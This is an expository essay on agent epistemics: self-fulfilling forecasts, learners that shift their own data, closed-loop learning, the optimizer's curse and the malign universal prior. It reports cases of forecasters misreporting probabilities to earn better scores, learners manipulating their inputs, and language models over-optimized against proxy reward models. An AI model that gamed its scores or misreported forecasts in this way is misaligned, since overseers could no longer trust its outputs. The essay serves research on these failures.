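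### Believing one falsehood to make other beliefs true

Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) considers similar cases in which nobody announces the belief. In the simplest case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any degree of confidence would therefore be accurate, as with the stall at b = 1, so he can't use evidence to choose one.

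In Greaves's most troubling case, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. The chance that each of them will come out is one minus half her confidence that there is a child in front of her, so each will come out with probability one half if she is certain, and all ten will come out if her confidence is zero.

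Suppose we measure Emily's accuracy with the quadratic rule. If she believes what she sees, she has no penalty for the visible child, but her best credence about each of the ten others is 0.5, which gives a total penalty of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she denies the visible child, she has a penalty of 1 for that belief, but she can be certain and correct about all the others, so her total is only 1. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, and most people think it would be irrational to accept.

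Epistemic consequentialism seems to recommend accepting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, this view holds that whether a belief is epistemically right depends only on how good its consequences are, and many consequentialists count accuracy as the relevant good.

Greaves compares theories that treat choosing a belief like choosing an act. In another of her cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty of embezzlement. The colleague is very good at predicting what Charlie believes, and if he predicted that she would think him guilty, he has probably scrambled some useful files. An evidential theory favours believing him innocent, because people who believe that tend to have reliable files, whereas a causal theory favours believing him guilty, because Charlie's belief can't change what he has already done. Greaves finds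 that a version of the causal theory handles most cases well, but it doesn't help with Emily, whose belief causes the children to come out. Greaves takes this as evidence of a mismatch between consequentialism and the ordinary idea of rational belief.

Some defenders of accuracy reply that a belief is supposed to fit the world, so it should be compared only with other beliefs about the same world, and Emily gets no credit for changing the world to suit her. Others hold that the epistemic good is knowledge rather than accuracy, and that it isn't the kind of good people should try to maximise. In contrast, *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that conflicts with the popular view that people should believe what is in fact true or likely, and responds to the objection about bribes.

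The first reply fits best with anchoring. Emily's total accuracy improves, but her belief about the visible child is false, and she adopted it against the evidence. The bribe shows that an agent could raise its average accuracy by giving up the accuracy of any belief that has enough effect on the rest. The case is mostly hypothetical for people, who can rarely choose their beliefs, but an agent with access to its own memory could accept the offer by changing one number.

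### Choosing among fixed points

In October 2019 Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a company that builds a machine to predict anything its users ask about. The company's staff worry that the machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer describes how this could happen if the machine doesn't distinguish its answer from the event it predicts. The probability of the event given the answer then becomes the probability of the event given itself, which is one, so every answer looks certain to come true.

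A machine trained on past data might not represent its own answers, in which case it would have no reason to think this way. But Maxwell (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a machine could make self-fulfilling prophecies without a detailed model of itself. It might have only a rough idea of itself as one of the world's extremely good predictors. It would then expect whatever it predicted to come true, and several incompatible predictions could seem equally safe to make.

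Demski later described a decision theory that makes deliberate use of such predictions. FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, grew out of work by Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Demski and others. An agent starts with a map b, which takes any set of probabilities it might adopt and returns the probabilities that events would then have. It chooses its actual probabilities p under two constraints:

- Epistemic: b(p) = p, so p must be a fixed point.
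- Instrumental: among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

Under FixDT, Bob should be certain that he will clear the chasm, if he wants to clear it. Emily should refuse the bribe, because the child she can see is there whatever she believes, so a probability of zero for that child isn't a fixed point. In the bank-run example, FixDT would choose 0.1. The agent may hold only accurate beliefs, and it uses its goals only to choose among them when there is more than one option. Two FixDT agents with the same evidence and different goals could therefore hold different beliefs that are both accurate.

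Demski considers using this as a complete theory of action. A robot's motor could turn on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, so the robot would choose an action by choosing a belief. The robot would then have to learn which events respond to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it always could. Suppose the motor works, but the robot gives a lot of weight to a false hypothesis under which the motor is much less likely to turn on than the robot expects. That hypothesis can remove "on" from the robot's fixed points and leave only "off". The robot then expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses, true and false, predict this outcome, so the robot never learns which is correct.

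Learning is easier when a fixed point attracts nearby beliefs. If the newspaper's system forecasts a bank run with probability 0.15, the true probability is about 0.125, and correcting the error moves the forecast towards the fixed point at 0.1. The fixed point at 0.6 repels nearby forecasts. A forecast of 0.65 produces a true probability of about 0.66, so each correction moves the forecast further from 0.6. One commenter on FixDT sketched an agent that learns which of two systems it controls if it chooses only among attracting fixed points, and saw nothing wrong with that restriction. Demski had already said when he introduced FixDT that he disliked the restriction because the attracting fixed points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

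Another commenter objected that every agent fails to discover the benefits of actions it never tries, as when the greenhouse program never opens its roof vent. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks exploration is harder for a FixDT agent. The program can open the vent while doubting that this will help, but a FixDT agent can try a fixed point it doesn't believe in only by adopting beliefs that it expects to be wrong.

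Deliberate bias doesn't solve the problem either. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and finds that about 5% more occur than it predicts. Raising the forecasts to correct the error causes more runs each time, so the network's executives tell reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. Viewers may notice and add the 10% back. Even if they don't, the network is no longer reporting its real probabilities.

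### Learners that shift their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two very simple tests of whether ordinary learning algorithms would change their data to make their task easier. In both tests, a learner could gain by doing this but wasn't supposed to.

In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes its current error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed.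 Gradient descent still adjusted each learner only to reduce its current error, but selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier.

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current turn's reward by half a point and lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its present reward should defect, and ordinary learners did. Population-based training again led many agents to cooperate.

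In three of five runs, a simpler algorithm, Q-learning, also cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although it included no selection and ignored future rewards. Turns that follow cooperation pay more. Because the algorithm usually repeated its last move, it cooperated mostly on those turns, and it attributed the higher reward to its current move. The model that took its own choice of box as evidence about the prize made a similar mistake, but Q-learning's mistake made it better off.

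Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. They designed the simulation so that showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly competent before it can benefit from changing the data it receives. The simulation is weak evidence of how large the effect is on real platforms, because Krueger and colleagues chose how strongly users responded.

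*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) later addressed how to detect such effects from the outside, by looking in a continuing stream of data for changes that a model's own predictions have caused. This matters because, as the market stall shows, a model's error can fall either because the model has learned more about the world or because it has gained influence over it.

### Keeping predictions from acting on the world

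Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its surroundings more predictable, another learner would get the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both simple tests, although a few small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the news simulation. It also requires separate copies of the environment, which a program running a single greenhouse doesn't have.

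Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that a forecaster should predict a world that its forecast can't influence. On a small, random share of occasions, nobody reads the forecast until the outcome is known. Only those occasions count towards the score, so the forecaster gains nothing by trying to steer the outcome. For example, if the gardener hides the frost forecast on one night in fifty and leaves the heating off on those nights, the program has to predict what frost would do to an unheated greenhouse. That helps the gardener decide whether to heat, but it doesn't predict what will happen after the gardener reads the forecast and turns on the heating. Leaving the heating off also exposes the tomatoes to frost on some of the hidden nights.

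The gardener could instead ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision before choosing one. But according to Oesterheld and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a proper score can still reward misprediction. Suppose that on a very cold night the tomatoes have a 60% chance of surviving with heating and a 5% chance without it. The outcome without heating is much easier to predict, with an expected penalty of about 0.05 compared with 0.24. To get the lower penalty, the program could claim that the tomatoes have only a 1% chance with heating. The gardener would then leave the heating off, so nobody would test the claim.

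Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. If the scoring rule gives those occasions enough weight, the program scores best by reporting its actual forecasts for both options. The gardener would then have to leave the heating off on a few nights when the program has correctly predicted that this will kill the plants.

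For a forecaster that reports fixed points, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more modest precaution of using it only where there is a single fixed point and its consequences are acceptable. This avoids random choices and hidden forecasts, but someone must first find out how people would respond to every forecast the system might make. For a bank run, publishing a forecast of 0.9 may be the only way to observe how readers respond to it.

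## How strong control and strong search weaken the evidence

A newspaper that always publishes the same forecast can't find out how readers would respond to a different one. Similarly, an agent that always reacts to its surroundings in the same way may learn from its records that its methods work but not why, even if its forecasts influence nobody. An agent that searches through many plans has a different problem, because it usually overrates the plan that looks best.

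### Two greenhouses with the same log

Let x be the number of degrees by which the greenhouse is above its target of 20, and let u be the heating that the program supplies, measured from the level that normally holds the target. Suppose that from one minute to the next

next x = a × x + b × u + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain after a minute of normal heating, and b is the effect of one extra unit of heating. The program knows neither number. It adjusts the heating in proportion to the deviation, so u = −k × x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

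next x = (a − b × k) × x + noise

The program can therefore learn only a − b × k from the log. If k is 1, a greenhouse with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and one with a = 1.4 and b = 1.0 both keep 0.4 of each deviation, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the heater stuck at its normal level, though, deviations would shrink by 10% a minute in the first greenhouse and grow by 40% a minute in the second. The program's beliefs about a and b aren't responsive at all, because the log would show no sign of it if the first greenhouse turned into the second overnight.

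*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) shows that the same thing happens in linear systems with many variables whenever the control is a fixed multiple of the current state. Better control can even hide that the heater has any effect. If k is 1.8 in the first greenhouse, a − b × k is zero, so the program cancels each deviation within a minute and the next temperature is pure noise. The heating is then uncorrelated with the temperature a minute later, even though the heater keeps the temperature steady.

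This ignorance doesn't always matter. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) calls an error invisible if data collected under the best control can't reveal it, and harmless if it doesn't make the control worse. If heating is free, the best k is a/b, and the data collected at that setting reveal this ratio. The data still can't distinguish the (a, b) pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (1.8, 1.0), but the best k is 1.8 for both.

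Heating usually costs something, so an error the program can't detect can do harm. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and each minute costs the square of the deviation plus 0.3125 times the square of the heating adjustment. A program that believes the pair is (0.9, 0.5) will calculate that the best k is exactly 1 and expect an average cost of about 1.56. If the true pair is (1.4, 1.0), it will get exactly the temperatures and costs it expects, so it will never discover that a k of 1.16 would lower the cost by about 3.5%.

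### Persistent excitation

Control engineers avoid this problem by requiring persistent excitation, which means that the signals going into the estimate must keep varying in every direction. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a formal definition. Let φ be the list of measured quantities, here x and u. There must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, from every starting time t,

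the sum of φφᵀ over the window from t to t + T ≥ α × I

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, if someone takes any weighted combination of x and u, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and adds up its squares over the window, the total must be at least α. The program with k = 1 fails because x + u is always zero, however much x and u vary separately.

It can pass by adding small random probes to the heating. If u = −x + η, where η is the probe, then

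next x = (a − b) × x + b × η + noise

The program can get b from the response to the probes and a − b from the rest of the log. Changing k for a while would also work, since the program would then have two equations for two unknowns. A rule that also responds to older readings would work too. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes that identification is impossible with constant feedback and no outside disturbance, but possible with sufficiently complex feedback.

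Probes make the temperature less steady, so designers shrink them over time. The loss from a probe depends on its square, so probes with a typical size of t^(−1/4) at minute t add a loss of about t^(−1/2). *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* explains that the errors in a and b then also shrink like t^(−1/4), so acting on these errors adds about t^(−1/2) too. The total extra loss after T minutes is proportional to √T, and no method does better in the worst case. The average extra loss per minute therefore falls towards zero. Smaller probes would leave the program acting on bad estimates for longer, and larger ones would add more loss than the better estimates would prevent.

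### Quiet periods and sudden failures

Without excitation, an agent's estimates can get worse while its performance looks perfect. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), the control theorist Brian Anderson described bursting, in which a controller works well for long periods and then briefly goes badly wrong.

*A Historical Perspective* works through Anderson's example of a system with two unknown numbers, a and b. If the temperature y is measured in units of the target, the target is 1. The program sets the heating to q − p × y and adjusts p and q as it learns. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the ideal values are p = 1.8 and q = 2. But once the temperature is steady at the target, the heating depends only on q − p, which is 0.2. Small disturbances can therefore push p and q up together without any visible effect.

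Each minute, any deviation from the target temperature is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5 × p. If p drifts to 3.9, the multiplier is −1.05, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 5% each minute. If someone then opens the door and cools the greenhouse by a tenth of a degree, the program overcorrects in alternating directions, and the swings reach 10 degrees after about an hour and a half. The swings are also excellent evidence about p, so the program soon corrects its estimate. The temperature then settles, and p and q can start to drift again.

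A better updating rule can't remove the problem. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms*, derived a lower bound on how badly a wide class of estimation algorithms can perform when there are disturbances and too little excitation. One remedy is to keep the excitation large compared with the disturbances. Another is to stop the estimates from drifting, as *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) does by penalising estimates for moving away from a fixed initial guess. But during a quiet period, the estimate then depends more on the designer's guess than on the greenhouse.

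### When an agent stops testing what it believes

The program that settled on k = 1 is in a self-confirming equilibrium, as the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called it in 1993. In this equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and everything they observe fits those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never come up. The program's belief in the pair (0.9, 0.5) leads to actions that produce no evidence against it, but unlike a self-fulfilling prediction, it doesn't make itself true.

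An agent can end up in this position even if it plans ahead perfectly and knows the value of information. In 1988 the economists David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer studied a decision-maker who controls a random process with unknown parameters and learns by Bayes' rule. The decision-maker's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth, because the best action under the final beliefs may provide no further information. This is known as incomplete learning. *A Historical Perspective* cites similar results for adaptive controllers, whose estimates can converge to false values with positive probability.

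For instance, suppose the greenhouse program has never opened its roof vent. It gives a probability p to the hypothesis that an open vent would raise the daily yield from 1 to 1.2. Otherwise, a single day with the vent open would destroy that day's yield, and the program would know to keep it shut. If the program counts each day 0.9 times as much as the one before, a permanent gain of 0.2 a day is worth 2 in total, so the trial is worthwhile if

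p × 2 > (1 − p) × 1

which means p must be above one third. A program that starts at 0.3 will never open the vent, although by its own estimate there is a 30% chance that it is giving up a fifth more tomatoes for ever. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the evidence isn't free. If the program counts each day 0.99 times as much as the last, the gain is worth 20 and the threshold falls to about 5%. Patience therefore makes an agent test more of its beliefs, but there is always some probability below which it won't bother.

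Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior takes this to an extreme. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* starts with any computable policy, such as never opening the vent, and any universal mixture ξ, which is AIXI's usual weighted average of all computable environments. It then defines an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

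½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI is 99% sure that departing from the policy leads to disaster. It values any departure at no more than 0.0099, even if ξ predicts perfect rewards afterwards. It therefore sticks to the policy as long as ξ predicts an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. It breaks away only when it has almost nothing left to lose.

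This prior is artificial, but it gives some probability to every computable environment, which is all the definition of a universal prior requires. A broad hypothesis class therefore does not protect against dogmatism.

### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

An agent can correct this by exploring, which means sometimes taking actions that don't look best. Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling can reduce AIXI's problem with bad priors. In the linear greenhouse, exploration is also safe. The effect of heating is proportional to its amount, so the agent can learn what a lot of heating would do by trying a tiny amount.

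Many actions have no tiny version. Suppose the greenhouse has a lever that the program has never pulled. It might double the yield for ever, or it might permanently cut the power to the program's chip. Consider two schedules for trying it:

| Chance of pulling the lever on day t, if it is still untried | Chance that the program never pulls it |
|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 1/2 |

The first schedule guarantees that the program will find out what the lever does, but also that it will lose its power if the lever is dangerous. The second gives it an even chance of avoiding a dangerous lever and an even chance of never finding a wonderful one. No schedule can do better on both counts, because the program can't tell the two kinds of lever apart before it pulls one.

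Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They considered agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying actions that look bad, since any of them might lead to something better. They showed that, under an assumption about the true environment, the agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current situation. They suggest that an agent could explore by letting a mentor take over, and so learn from someone who already knows which actions to avoid.

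Practical methods for linear control also rely on outside knowledge. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues starts with a setting of k that its designers know is stable. If the system strays beyond a fixed limit or the estimates become implausible, the algorithm returns to that setting permanently. Its performance guarantee depends on making such a return very unlikely, because returning too early can leave it with mediocre control for the rest of the run.

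### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Control limits the data that an agent collects, while search affects how far it should trust its own estimates, even if each one is unbiased on its own. Suppose the greenhouse program compares N heating schedules that would all save the same amount of gas. Its estimate for each schedule has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest error.

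The chance that all N errors are below some value z is

Φ(z)ᴺ

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single normally distributed error is below z. For 10 schedules, this reaches one half when z is about 1.50, so the largest error is as likely to be above 1.50 as below it. For 1,000 schedules, the halfway point is about 3.20. The averages are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 3.24. The program therefore overrates its choice by about one and a half standard deviations in the first case and more than three in the second. The growth is slow, and even a million schedules raise the average only to about 4.86.

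Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and stressed that it comes from selection, not from bias in the estimates. The argument also works when the options differ in value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the true value of whatever the agent picks. So on average the winning estimate can't be too low, and it is too high whenever errors sometimes affect which option wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors then change the choice less often.

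An ordinary audit would miss this failure of accuracy. If an auditor checked all 1,000 estimates against the truth, the errors would average about zero. The bias appears only in the estimate the program acts on.

An agent that acts on an overrated option at least finds out that it was overrated, whereas it may never try an underrated one, like the vent. One method in adaptive control makes use of this by keeping a range of plausible values for the unknown numbers and acting as if the most favourable ones were true. The agent then either gets a good result or learns that it was too optimistic. Optimism therefore helps exploration, but an honest forecast of how the chosen plan will turn out needs scepticism. An agent can have both if it uses an optimistic estimate to choose a plan and a separate, more sceptical one to forecast the result.

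### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Suppose the true values of the schedules are themselves normally distributed around zero with variance V, and the errors have variance E. The best estimate of a schedule's true value is then

V / (V + E) × (raw estimate)

If V and E are both 1, the program should halve every estimate. The best of 1,000 schedules will have a raw estimate of about 4.58 on average, and its true value will average 2.29, which matches the halved estimate. Selecting the best schedule can't bias the halved estimate, because the program chose using only the estimates, and the formula already takes those into account.

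Halving every estimate keeps their order the same, but when some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking each according to its reliability can change which option looks best. If V is 1, an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second option is the better choice. The order can also change when every estimate has the same error distribution. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value has a variance of 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10. A raw estimate of 9.3 then almost certainly comes from a true value of −0.7, and a raw estimate of −8.8 from a true value of 1.2. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed can remove nearly all of the noise.

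The correction depends on the prior. Suppose the program still halves its estimates, but the schedules differ less than its prior implies and V is only 0.25. It should then divide its estimates by five. Because it only halves them, it will overrate the best of 10 schedules by about 0.5 and the best of 1,000 by about 1.1. A prior that sets V too low will make the program underrate the best schedule. In both cases, the same mistake in the prior produces a larger error when the program searches more schedules.

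### Searching until the estimates fail

A wrong picture of the errors can be worse, because a wider search may then lead to worse choices as well as bigger disappointments. Suppose the true values of the schedules have a standard deviation of 1 and the program usually estimates them exactly. But for one schedule in a thousand, a fault in the simulator adds 10 to the estimate, and the program doesn't know about the fault. On average, the schedule it picks turns out as follows:

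| Schedules compared | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The program usually finds a good schedule when it searches 100, but when it searches 10,000 it almost always picks one that the simulator scores incorrectly, and it does no better than it did with 10. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can have the same effect without any single fault. A very high estimate then nearly always results from a large error, so an agent that knew this would lower the estimate almost to the average.

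Demski and Garrabrant treat these as two kinds of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. The optimizer's curse is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. In extremal Goodhart, the search goes beyond the range in which the correlation holds. They point out that the Bayesian correction handles both in principle, but only if the agent's prior includes the ways its estimates can actually fail. They also doubt that anyone could rely on a prior to reveal flaws in plans that a search selected because they score well under that prior.

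Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model to score well on the imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of many answers. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell. Africa and Ting found a similar gap between reward and accuracy when they used Llama to grade its own summaries.

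An agent can also limit the damage by searching less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-looking fraction f of some trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is c, the average overestimate of the chosen option is at most

c / f

In the example with the faulty simulator, c is 0.01. A program that picks at random from the top 1% overrates its choice by 1 on average, which is exactly the limit. One in ten of its choices has a faulty estimate, but the average true value is about 2.4, higher than in any row of the table. These results don't get worse if the program examines more schedules. But someone has to supply the trusted set and the value of c. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep this restraint when it rewrites itself.

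### What grows with power

A more powerful agent can compare more plans, so its raw estimate of the best-looking plan has to become more biased. The agent can correct for this by shrinking the estimate toward its prior or by measuring the chosen plan again. If the greenhouse program picks the best of 1,000 schedules and then makes a fresh estimate of that schedule alone, the error in the new estimate played no part in the choice and averages zero. Remeasuring works even if the program's prior is wrong, but it fails if both estimates share a fault, as they would if they came from the same faulty simulator. An agent that has replaced all its instruments and tests with its own designs may have no independent measurement left to make.

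A powerful program can also avoid losing the information about a and b. A stronger heater makes it easier to send a clear probe, and a program that expects to run for years can spread the disturbance over more time. It can't learn how the temperature responds while holding it perfectly still, but the disturbance it needs becomes very small.

Traps are harder to offset, because greater power usually puts more irreversible actions within reach, and no experiment by the agent can make the first trial of such an action safe. A mentor, someone else's records or a test on an expendable copy may provide the missing evidence, but the agent then has to trust that this evidence applies to its own case.

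## Hypotheses on which the agent is being deceived

A mentor or someone else's records can help an agent only if they are real. An agent that considers every possible world also has to consider worlds in which someone is faking everything it observes. People mostly ignore such possibilities, but some researchers argue that an ideal reasoner would find them harder to dismiss, and think the problem gets worse as its decisions become more important.

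### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, which favors shorter programs, gives a lot of weight to programs that contain intelligent life. He argued that some of that life would try to manipulate anyone who used the prior to make decisions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the steps of the argument.

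Suppose the greenhouse program uses the universal prior to predict its thermometer. One program that produces the right readings simulates our universe from the beginning. This may not take much code, because the laws of physics may be simple and a program's running time doesn't affect its prior probability. But the code must also specify where in the universe the thermometer is and how to turn its state into digits, which Xu expects to be very complicated.

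A rival program simulates a different universe and reads its output from one easily described spot. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output would together take about 16 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and he allows 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind. By comparison, he estimates that an agent has about a million bytes of information when it makes an important decision.

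The rival program matches the thermometer only if the inhabitants of its universe make it match. They might discover that their physics is simple and infer that the universal prior gives weight to whatever their universe outputs. They could then simulate other universes, look for agents that use the prior, and copy one agent's observations into places that a short program would be likely to read.

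They would choose to copy agents that have important decisions to make and whose version of the prior happens to favour the simulators' universe, rather than copying agents at random. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls this the anthropic update and points out that prediction with the universal prior can't make this update on its own. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the simulators gain the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits of program length.

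With invented figures, the two programs might compare like this:

| Bits needed for | Our universe | The simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Finding the place to read | 300 | 50 |
| Choosing which agent to copy | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 500 | 470 |

A difference of 30 bits makes the simulators' program about a billion times as likely. Past readings can't change this ratio, because both programs predict them perfectly.

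The programs' predictions differ only when the simulators have something to gain. Suppose the owner asks the greenhouse program which of two control systems to install. The simulators could arrange their copy so that one system leads to ideal readings and the other to disaster. The program would then predict those results, and the owner would install the system the simulators wanted.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one that always predicts well, because nobody has to write the deception into the program. It follows from the goals of the creatures that evolve inside it.

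The guarantee about total surprise doesn't prevent the deception either. If the true program is 500 bits long, the guarantee allows about 500 bits of extra surprise, and an agent that gives the truth a probability of one in a billion at the crucial moment uses only 30 of them. The simulators' program then loses nearly all its weight, but the owner has already installed the wrong system. If the false forecast was about the system the owner rejected, it may never be tested.

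If this argument is right, power is itself a source of error. Nobody would go to this trouble to influence a program that controls one greenhouse, but a program that ran every power station would be a better target, even with the same sensors and reasoning.

### Anthropic capture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a related idea he called anthropic capture, in which an AI system that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Bostrom discussed this as a possible way to control such a system.

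Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior. In his story, people ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they go to war with an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. It concludes that its simulators probably share the aliens' values and will reward surrender, so it predicts that the president will be happier if they surrender.

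The people in the story can't apply this reasoning to themselves. A simulation that uses little compute would contain only the oracle and its observations, so a farmer who loses his land has much less reason than the oracle to think that he is simulated. The oracle answers that it is probably in such a simulation, and so the farmer probably doesn't exist.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities without considering what was at stake. Suppose the oracle assigns a probability of 0.999 to being in a simulation, where surrender gains 1 unit of value, and 0.001 to being in the real world, where war gains a million units. The expected gain is about 1 from surrender and 1,000 from war, so an agent that maximises expected value would choose war while still believing that it is almost certainly in a simulation.

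This protects the agent's actions but leaves its beliefs unanchored. It also fails if the simulators can offer rewards as large as anything in the real world, or if the agent is still learning its goals from observations, since the simulators could fake those observations too.

### Could the simulators manage it?

In 2021 Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants of a simulated universe couldn't know where to write their message. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has separate instructions for its working memory and its output. The inhabitants live in the working memory and never see the output. In one of Cohen's examples, from a thread under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, the machine has 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely options. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 3⁸⁰, or about 127 bits.

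Christiano replied that the true explanation has the same problem. In the Game of Life, the data on a hard drive would be a jumble of cells moving across the grid, and no simple output instruction would read it. The inhabitants only have to make their output easier to read than that. They could write in many places at once, for example in giant clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe. He accepted that a camera on Earth has some advantage because it exists earlier, in a less cluttered world, but thought this advantage was small.

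Cohen then suggested a competing program that searches directly for observations that feed into important decisions and outputs those, with no inhabitants and no deception. He roughly estimated that this program would take 30 bits and the route through a civilisation between 80 and 100. Christiano thought that whatever such a program searched for, a civilisation could deliberately build something simpler to find. They ended with different guesses about the program lengths, which nobody knows how to calculate.

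In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises another objection, about computation. The universal prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can therefore influence this prior but can't study how it is used. They can simulate agents that use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs. A program that has to simulate a whole universe is extremely slow, so the simulators can't influence such a method.

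A commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the government. nostalgebraist accepts that it may be possible to understand a search without carrying it out, but says that presentations of the argument assume this.

Simulators with different goals might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu answers that one simple universe may dominate, because weight falls steeply with program length. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight, the simulators in each could act with a probability of 1%, for a penalty of less than seven bits.

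### A partial change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) argues that the universal prior makes a mistake that simulators could exploit. He had previously thought that the prior was correct, so that if it gave simulators serious weight, people should too. The mistake is that it treats the agent as standing outside the world, and so doesn't assume that the agent runs on a computer. An embedded agent knows that anything that reasons about its universe is probably attached to a robot or a brain. The universal prior doesn't favor those places over the inside of a star as the source of the agent's observations, so it gives a low probability to their coming from a decision-maker. This favors the hypothesis that the observations come from simulators, because simulators would only copy decision-makers.

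Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. The simulators can run a trillion copies of the agent's world, and when a copy has served its purpose, they can replace it with one that still matches the real history. The total weight on the simulators' hypotheses then doesn't fall as the agent makes more normal observations.

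Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the simulators intervene. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits, so they can describe at most about one in a thousand of the first million moments. The agent should eventually learn that interventions don't happen, but this could take many years, and fear of simulators could still affect its decisions at important moments.

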